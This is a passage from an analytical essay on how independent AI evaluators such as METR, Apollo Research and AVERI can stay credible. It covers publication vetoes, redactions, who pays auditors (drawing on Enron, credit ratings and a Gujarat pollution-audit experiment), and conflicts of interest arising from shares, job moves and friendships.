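| OpenAI, August 2026 | Transcripts, message board, researchers | Redact non-public information | About 700 agents attacked; no verdict on OpenAI's safeguards |
| Anthropic, 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Veto or redact | Risk probably low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
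| Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The review of 20 October contains some of METR's bluntest criticism, even though Anthropic had the right to block its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed minor wording and points of method during Anthropic's review, but none of their conclusions.

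This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the veto can still do harm. The public sees only the reviews that a company allowed. An auditor that knows about a veto may also soften its draft in advance, and the list of redactions would not show this. Anthropic did not use its veto in this case, but it might when more is at stake.

The case for the 2025 review process is somewhat better documented. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic check the text, on the informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information and not approve conclusions. Anthropic did not change the text. But the number of issues METR raised fell between drafts, from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its own report in response.

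### What redactions hide

Ten days before METR's November publications, six of its staff had been working in Anthropic's offices for at least a few days, with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

 Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

Closer access gave METR more to report but restricted how much of its evidence it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

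METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether any finding depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A statement of this kind is much better than silence, because readers learn that they are relying on METR's judgement and roughly where. However, METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Outside experts can't see this evidence, although it is the kind they would be most useful in interpreting.

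*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing evidence should come before verifying claims. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI, but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She therefore argues that an outside investigator should work like a scientist and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgement on every hard question.

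Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn in practical detail how their competitors handle safety problems, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because Cotra wants rivals to learn from the evidence and Anthropic wants to avoid speeding them up. Both can be right, depending on the information. Describing how a company checks its agents for misbehaviour would mostly help rivals with safety, while describing how AI speeds up its research might mostly help them build stronger models. This difference may be why METR could publish so much about the OpenAI incident and so little of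 its best evidence on research at Anthropic.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's answer is to show this information to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

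The security argument for confidentiality is strong where a report would reveal an unrepaired weakness. It also applies to information the auditor holds, since a thief may find it easier to steal a company's secrets from a small non-profit than from the company itself. The commercial argument is harder for outsiders to assess, because the same paragraph can contain both embarrassing and commercially valuable facts, and the company has a reason to call both trade secrets.

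An auditor can help by judging the redactions as well as the report. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to do this publicly. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had reasonably weighed them against the public interest, and whether anything removed was material to METR's own disagreements with the report. It found the redactions justified overall. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about the differences between its models, and the final report included more detail. Such a summary is often a good compromise, because the public can follow the argument without seeing the numbers.

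Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer trains a model on them, a good score may show only that the model has seen the answers. An evaluator that tests a model on the company's servers has to send its questions there, so it needs the company to promise not to train on them. METR's 2025 review ends with a unique string of characters of the kind developers can use to find a document and keep it out of training data, but this works only if developers look for it.

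An evaluator that keeps its tests private is, like the company, asking the public to trust what the public can't inspect. Cotra concedes that even the OpenAI investigation, whose guiding aim was transparency, did not publish its prompts or code. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing tests once it has replaced them and letting another evaluator inspect the current ones.

### AEF-1 and better contracts

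AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on independence, access and transparency, is meant to give evaluators common terms so that each one doesn't have to bargain alone. This should help because companies can otherwise choose whichever evaluator asks for least.

METR helped found the forum, but the pilot it began two months later still let companies withdraw without public disclosure. After the pilot, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

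METR's experience suggests some terms that an auditor should ask for before it starts. The most important is the right to announce that the work has begun, so that an audit can't be dropped without readers noticing. The auditor should also have the right to say what the company withheld or ruled out of scope, and how much this matters to the conclusion. The company could still check the draft for confidential information, but within a fixed time and without a veto. These terms wouldn't oblige a company to give the auditor access, but readers would know when it had refused.

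## Who should pay the auditor?

In most kinds of auditing, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. This *auditee-pays model* is convenient because the company benefits from being believed and can afford the bill. It also gives the auditor an incentive to please the company. Better contracts don't remove that incentive, because an auditor with the right to publish bad news may still worry about not being hired again.

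### Enron and the rating agencies

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's accountants met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), they talked about the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was earning money from a side partnership, and estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. They judged the risks manageable and kept the client.

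Enron went bankrupt that December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm gave up its licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times recounts that the firm's reputation never recovered.

People often cite this case as proof that fees corrupt auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The trade publication *CFO* reported that Andersen's chief executive dismissed that idea at the time. The February meeting shows that the accountants had the fees in mind, but we can't tell from it what they would have decided about a client that paid less.

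Credit ratings offer a better comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies of how such fees affect ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

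After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. American companies still pay their own auditors. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

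### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants there to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these seemingly strict rules, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that an honest one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study.

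The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that the researchers judged subject to the audit rule. They randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
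3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements *backchecks*.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

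Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without looking oddly low.

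Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. These results fit the formula for clean reports in the section on credibility. If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, the published figures imply roughly the following:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to backchecks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
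| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean reading | 34% | 8% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the view that auditors who depend on clients can't help being biased, because these firms reported more truthfully as soon as they had an incentive to.

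About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

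The size of the effect also depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the measured reduction in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think the high readings were real, since the same plants had long records of violations. Still, the evidence that the reform made auditors more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much it reduced pollution.

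### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment measured the combined effect of the whole package, but not the separate effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the backchecks, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each part alone.

There is some weaker evidence on the separate effects of the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. When the bonus began, auditors in the new system reported pollution about 0.26 standard deviations higher, interrupting a downward trend. Duflo and colleagues take this as a sign that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants in the old system after a recent backcheck there, probably because they realised that someone might check them anywhere.

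Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can pocket the money. Paying auditors from a central pool would do little if plants could still choose a lenient one. Backchecks would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won auditors business, and random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

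So the experiment doesn't prove that someone other than the audited company must pay. Gujarat's later reform suggests that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. In 2015 the state introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so neither the plant nor the regulator picks them. But plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, J-PAL reports. The reform also kept the rechecks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study.

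### How far does this carry over to AI?

AI companies, like the plants in Gujarat, usually choose who tests them. But AI evaluators are probably more honest than the Gujarat auditors were. Many of those auditors were selling a report that plants needed only to satisfy the law. Organisations such as METR were founded by people worried about AI, and few would pay for an AI evaluation that nobody believed. A similar reform in AI would therefore probably have fewer false reports to remove.

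Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and 34 in the second, and any of them could take the same measurements. A company that needs a test for biological risks may have only two or three qualified evaluators available. Auditors also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings such as finance, where an auditor has to get to know a client, and this seems right for AI too.

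Backchecks carry over fairly well to AI audits. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, with access to the same records. Two competent teams may still disagree about what a model can do, because the result depends on how skilfully they prompt it. A pay formula like the one in Gujarat would therefore penalise evaluators for some honest disagreements, and might lead them to copy each other's methods. Using backchecks to find careless work or softened findings would be safer than using them to set bonuses.

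The greatest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity after a bad report, while an AI company decides for itself what to do about an embarrassing finding that METR publishes. Honest auditing might leave AI companies' behaviour unchanged unless customers, insurers or governments act on the reports.

### How AI evaluators fund themselves

METR relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which includes money that an employee asks a charity to pass on.

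METR's rules were once looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal, *FYI*, METR said it was open to gifts from AI company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In *Why donate?*, METR says it relies on donors because a wide range of independent supporters keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. It can also choose projects that no company would commission.

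But the companies do give METR large amounts of free model use, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. The earlier appeal listed this among the "conflicting incentives" to which METR was not immune. Free use during an evaluation is like a company opening its books to an accountant, and there is little reason to object to it. Free use for METR's other research is closer to a gift, because METR would have to pay for it if the company withdrew it. METR could reduce the problem by publishing the approximate value of each company's contribution.

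Donors can bias an evaluator's judgement too. People who fund the study of catastrophic risks from AI mostly believe those risks are serious, so an evaluator that keeps finding nothing to worry about may have more trouble raising money. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions could reasonably point this out. Having many donors reduces the pressure only if they don't all want the same answer.

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it tests to pay a market rate. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it wants evaluation to become an established industry like others and thinks evaluators deserve fair pay for their work. It describes charging companies as the arrangement for now, until other ways of paying evaluators become promising.

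Apollo Research doesn't accept these fees if they depend on the result, and it doesn't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff off any evaluation in which they have a financial interest.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result is a minimum, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that an evaluator can still expect more work if the news is good. Random assignment in Gujarat addressed this, because a plant's opinion of its auditor no longer affected the auditor's next job. One strong advantage of fees over donations is that they grow with the amount of auditing, whereas donors might not keep up if every frontier company wanted several audits a year.

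AVERI, the institute that promotes AI auditing, takes a position between the two. It refuses cash from AI developers but accepts API credits, which pay for using a model through the developer's programming interface. It also takes donations from current and former AI company employees below executive level. Brundage told Kahn that these donors know what their companies would rather hide and want those companies held to account.

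That is a fair argument, since an employee who gives money to a group demanding outside audits is unlikely to be trying to protect the company from scrutiny. But many employees also own shares in their company, and outsiders can't easily tell what a donor wants. AVERI can take this risk more easily than METR because it doesn't sell audits or routinely judge particular companies. The stricter rule suits METR because it has to persuade sceptics that Anthropic's staff didn't influence its verdict on the company.

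Kahn reports that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, has another kind of interest in auditing. It is a specialist insurer that writes standards for AI and gains if audits against such standards become common. Its donation gives AVERI a reason to favour more auditing, but not to go easy on a developer.

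Evaluators backed by venture capital face other pressures. Irregular, which tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, announced $80 million of funding in 2025 from investors including Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. Investors' money lets an evaluator hire quickly and turn down a bad contract, but investors eventually want growth, and an evaluator with so few possible clients can't easily grow if it annoys those clients. An investor that owns shares in both the auditor and the company it audits may also lose money when the auditor publishes a damaging finding. An evaluator in this position should at least publish its investors' stakes in AI companies.

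State-funded institutes don't need any company's business, but they are more exposed to political pressure. UK AISI reports £66 million a year in public funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, which is far more than most private evaluators could raise. But ministers decide its budget, and the same ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country. The companies also control the institute's access to unreleased models, unless a law requires them to provide it.

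### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

Epoch AI, a research non-profit, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who had written problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark hadn't known that OpenAI was funding it. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

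Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. He admitted Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

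Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But readers who had just learned of a secret contract had less reason to accept an innocent explanation.

Epoch AI was building a test, not auditing a company, but an auditor could easily make the same mistake. There was nothing wrong with OpenAI paying for hard problems, which are expensive to write. If Epoch AI had announced the funding and OpenAI's access in November, mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have allowed for both when they saw the score.

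An auditor should therefore refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funders. It should disclose a payment before the first result appears, and say what the payer received in return. In this case, OpenAI's access to the solutions was more relevant to the score than the amount it paid. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. METR already promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it couldn't resolve.

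Disclosure has limits, of course. Enron disclosed what it paid Andersen, and investors bought its shares anyway.

### How much may one client pay?

Accountants try to limit how much an audit firm depends on one client. If a listed client supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years in a row, the international ethics code treats this as a warning sign and requires another accountant to review the work. British rules set the threshold at 10% for listed companies, and a firm that expects to exceed it regularly must give up the audit.

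A specialist AI auditor would struggle to meet either standard. If all its income came from the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each paid the same, each would supply 16.7%, which is over both limits. Unequal payments would put at least one client further over, because if one paid less than average, another would have to pay more.

With more realistic fees, the auditor depends more on its largest client. Suppose five of the companies each buy a basic audit for $450,000, the middle of the range for AAL-1, and one buys a more thorough audit for $1 million. The auditor then earns $3.25 million, 31% of it from the largest client.

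The auditor can reduce these shares with income from elsewhere. If *n* clients pay equal fees and a share *g* of total income comes from other sources, each client supplies (1 − *g*)/*n* of the total. With six clients, the auditor needs 10% of its income from elsewhere to reach the 15% line and 40% to reach the 10% line. In the example with unequal fees, it would need another $6.75 million a year to bring its largest client down to 10%. This could come from donations, government contracts or work for companies that use AI without developing it.

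A large professional firm can earn little of its revenue from one client and still have partners who depend on that client, as Andersen did with Enron. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001. The $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was less than 1% of that, and even the $100 million it hoped to earn would have been only about 1%. Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the account and whose careers depended on it.

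An audit firm with a new AI practice could have the same problem. OpenAI might supply 0.1% of the firm's revenue but half the revenue of the team that audits OpenAI. So an auditor should publish its largest client's share of revenue for the team that does the work as well as for the whole organisation.

Small specialist auditors shouldn't have to close because they fail a test written for accountants with hundreds of clients. An auditor that gets more than the permitted share of its income from one client could ask another evaluator to review its report before publication, much as the international code requires, and tell readers how large that share is. It should also keep enough money in reserve, such as a year's costs, to survive losing its largest client, so that it can publish a report the client hates.

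### Who else could pay?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of what it spends on data centres and other capital for general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 would be $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them from it.

This would be plenty for the audits that are now feasible, since the smallest of these contributions would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1. Governing the fund is harder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, could start it. If the companies also appointed the people who run it, they could still favour lenient auditors as a group. Koivula and Tlaie want civil society to be represented and assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference.

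A pool also creates a new kind of dependence, because an auditor that gets all its work from the fund has only one source of income. That is acceptable if the fund wants accurate reports and checks whether it gets them, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but it would be dangerous if the fund mainly wanted to keep its contributors from leaving.

A company could leave a voluntary fund whenever it disliked a finding. A compulsory levy would prevent this, and Brundage and colleagues note that even a small one could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. The PCAOB is a close precedent in finance. It pays for its inspections of auditors largely with a compulsory fee on listed companies. But a levy needs a law, and the United States has so far relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies.

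Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might demand audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI.

But an insurer only cares about losses that it would have to pay for. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model causes $10 billion of harm, and that the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million. The expected harm is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it would be unwilling to spend more than $1 million on an audit, even one that removed the risk entirely. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be too global and systemic for insurance to work as it does for cars, and they want stronger liability laws. Insurers seem best suited to paying for audits that look for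 ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records.

Customers could pay as well, particularly hospitals and banks that want to use AI for important work. They would want honest answers, but each would prefer to read a report that another customer had paid for. A large government buyer could get around this by ordering an audit and publishing the result.

Regulators could pay auditors directly or from a pool of companies' money that they manage. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, and a regulator can also punish a company for a bad result. The regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit, and protection from a government that wants good news about its AI industry.

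Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of these options, because there is very little evidence on how well they work. AI companies could adopt the cheapest part of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They would still pay for their own audits, but at a fixed price. An outside body would pick the auditor from a list of qualified ones and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. Companies would no longer be able to choose a lenient auditor, though they could still decline to be audited until a law required it.

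## How can auditors be independent when the experts come from the companies?

If a public fund pays an AI auditor and a neutral body assigns its clients, the auditor has no reason to please the company it is assessing, but its staff may still have their own reasons. One evaluator may own shares in the company, and another may hope to work there next year.

An auditor can't easily avoid this problem by hiring outsiders, because few of them know how a company trains a frontier model or where its safeguards tend to fail. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and no equity in the company they evaluate, but many people got their expertise and their equity from the same job. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every expert with shares in an AI company could leave too few qualified auditors.

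### Shares, old jobs, new jobs and friends

Owning shares in a company gives its auditor a direct reason to be lenient. If an auditor holds $2 million of the company's stock and a damning report would lower the price by 10%, publishing it would cost the auditor $200,000. An auditor who owns shares in a rival may instead gain from being too harsh. The *Conflicts of interest policy* of the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, therefore also counts financial interests in main competitors, customers and suppliers.

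A past job can bias an auditor even when they have no money at stake. Former employees may be judging their own work or the work of a team they liked. They may also accept the company's habits as normal because everyone around them did. Some leave angry and look for faults. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated the same model.

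**A future job** can be worth more than a shareholding, since AI companies pay far more than non-profits do. The prospect can tempt an evaluator even without an offer. Bak-Coleman found from METR's own disclosures that one evaluator on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job.

**Friends and partners** can sway an auditor, who may hesitate to report a harsh finding that could damage a friend's career, or may accept a friend's private assurance that the safeguards are fine in place of evidence. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, credits METR with candour but thinks the wording understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would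 normally count as conflicted, and Gyges suspects that METR would have to withdraw under the same rules.

People who own shares in AI companies sometimes argue that their friends and colleagues bias them much more than the shares do. They may be right, but that isn't a good reason to ignore the shares, because an audit organisation can require people to sell stock but not to end their friendships.

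### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far their conflicts of interest have compromised them, which they call "moral seduction". If they are right, an auditor could be biased without deliberately hiding a flaw for money. Appeals to ethics and threats of punishment would then do less than people hope, because both assume that auditors know when they are being unfair. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a statement to the SEC, made the same criticism of the usual response to accounting scandals.

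Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) in which students read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Each student played the buyer, the seller or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors' public valuations favoured their clients. The researchers then asked the auditors for a private estimate and promised to reward them for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors gave estimates that were 30% higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors. Since exaggerating would have cost them money, they seem to have believed their own figures.

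In the second experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five ambiguous pieces of accounting. Half imagined that the company responsible for the accounts had hired them, and the rest imagined working for a company that did business with it. Auditors in the first group were on average 30% more likely to decide that the accounts complied with the rules.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, conclude that mere affiliation with an interested party distorts people's judgement, even when they have clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements matched their private judgements.

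These experiments leave out things that might reduce bias in a real audit, such as a colleague who reviews the work and a reputation to protect. They also leave out things that might increase it, since the professionals only imagined having a client, whereas an AI evaluator may have a friend at the company or own shares in it.

Accountants have disputed how much follows from this research. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* disputes the American accountants' institute's claim that auditors can be independent enough for people to rely on them. Nelson, a critic, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

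The Gujarat experiment is some evidence for a less pessimistic view, but the auditors there were reporting readings from a measuring device. AI evaluators more often have to interpret unclear evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and unconscious bias can affect that kind of judgment most.

### Do people go easy on a future employer?

Studies of this question disagree, partly because they measure different things. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other companies they covered. This is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator who hopes for a job at the company under review.

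The prospect of another job can also make people tougher. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, their results suggest that lawyers enforced the rules more aggressively to show future employers their skill. They also found some signs of leniency in subgroups, including lawyers based in Washington.

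The difference may come from who was hiring. The SEC's lawyers often moved to law firms, which want people who know how to win cases, while the credit analysts moved to the companies they had been judging. An AI evaluator might move to either kind of employer, since a company with a serious safety team may well want to hire the person who found its worst flaw. But the evaluator can't be sure of that, so it would be risky to count on it.

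Research on financial auditors mostly looks at what happens after they join a client, when their old colleagues have to audit them. Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director made larger unusual accounting adjustments, which managers can use to make profits look better. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) compared companies that hired finance executives straight from their auditor with companies that didn't, and found no evidence of worse accounts. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker than in the study of credit analysts, but an auditor should still take care when a former colleague answers its questions for the company.

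### What the remedies cost

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy. It lets readers allow for the conflict, but they don't know how much to allow. According to the Management And Accounting Web's summary of the 2002 article, disclosure could even make the auditor more biased.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest was secret, and about $24 if the guessers knew about it. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning had freed them to exaggerate, or expected the guessers to discount what they said. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough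 to offset the exaggeration.

The advisers were strangers with nothing to lose, so an AI evaluator who discloses a conflict may well behave better than they did. Disclosure also lets an outsider such as Bak-Coleman complain. But an auditor shouldn't assume that disclosing a conflict resolves it.

**Recusal** means keeping someone with a conflict of interest off the audit. Each audit loses few people if recusal applies to one company at a time. Suppose an auditor has 20 evaluators, six of whom came recently from three AI companies, two from each. Barring them only from audits of their own former employers removes two people from each of those audits, while barring recent AI company employees from all audits removes six from every audit. Recusal also has to cover informal help, since someone who comments on every draft is still taking part in the audit.

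Recusal is most obviously useful when an auditor is negotiating for a job with a company they audit. Under the international accountants' code, members of an audit team should tell their firm when they start such negotiations. An AI audit organisation could require the same notice, move the person to other work at once, and have someone else review what they had already written.

Selling the shares removes the financial conflict entirely, but a former employee of a private company often can't do it. Private companies commonly restrict sales and only occasionally arrange for staff to sell, so the company partly controls when the auditor's employee becomes independent. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that former employees may be unable to sell at short notice. Promising the shares to charity removes the personal profit, but the owner may still want the gift to be large.

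Holdings through a fund are a much smaller problem. If an evaluator has $200,000 in an index fund and the audited company makes up 3% of it, a 10% fall in the company's share price costs the evaluator $600.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, which gives their loyalties time to fade. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in either direction, but don't say how long it should last. Since 2002, American law has barred an audit firm from auditing a listed company for a year if someone who worked on that audit for the firm becomes the company's chief executive or a top finance officer.

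Waiting makes a new recruit's inside knowledge much less useful, because knowledge about AI goes out of date so quickly. After a year, it would mostly concern models that no longer count as frontier AI.

Copying the American rule for people who move from auditor to company would also let AI companies get rid of their auditors. If METR had to stop auditing Anthropic whenever Anthropic hired one of METR's evaluators, Anthropic could remove METR by making a job offer. Few auditors could replace METR, so a better rule would restrict the evaluator or the company instead. Courts in California, where much of the industry is, generally won't enforce a contract that stops an employee from taking another job, so the auditor may need to offer evaluators pay during a waiting period or get the company to commit to not hiring them until it ends.

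**Public registers** list each auditor's affiliations and financial stakes in one place, so readers don't have to rely on what each report mentions. They also take away some of the auditors' privacy. A register could give shareholdings in broad bands, but publishing personal relationships would be intrusive. Those are better kept in a confidential record that an outside reviewer can inspect.

Brundage and colleagues raise the risk that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Signed findings make this harder, but they do less about unconscious bias, because a biased auditor who believes the conclusion will sign it.

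**A limited role** lets the auditor use a recent employee's knowledge without giving that person control over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest that where a long wait would be too restrictive, former employees could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task. But someone who picks weak tests can make a model look safe even if they don't write any of the report, so another expert needs to check the choice of tests.

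### What the current policies require

Apollo Research has the firmest rule, which requires anyone with a financial interest in the company being audited to recuse themselves. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. This is more flexible and can cover friendships as well as money, but outsiders have less idea in advance whom METR would exclude. Under the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company and must disclose indirect conflicts, while other team members may own shares if they disclose them.

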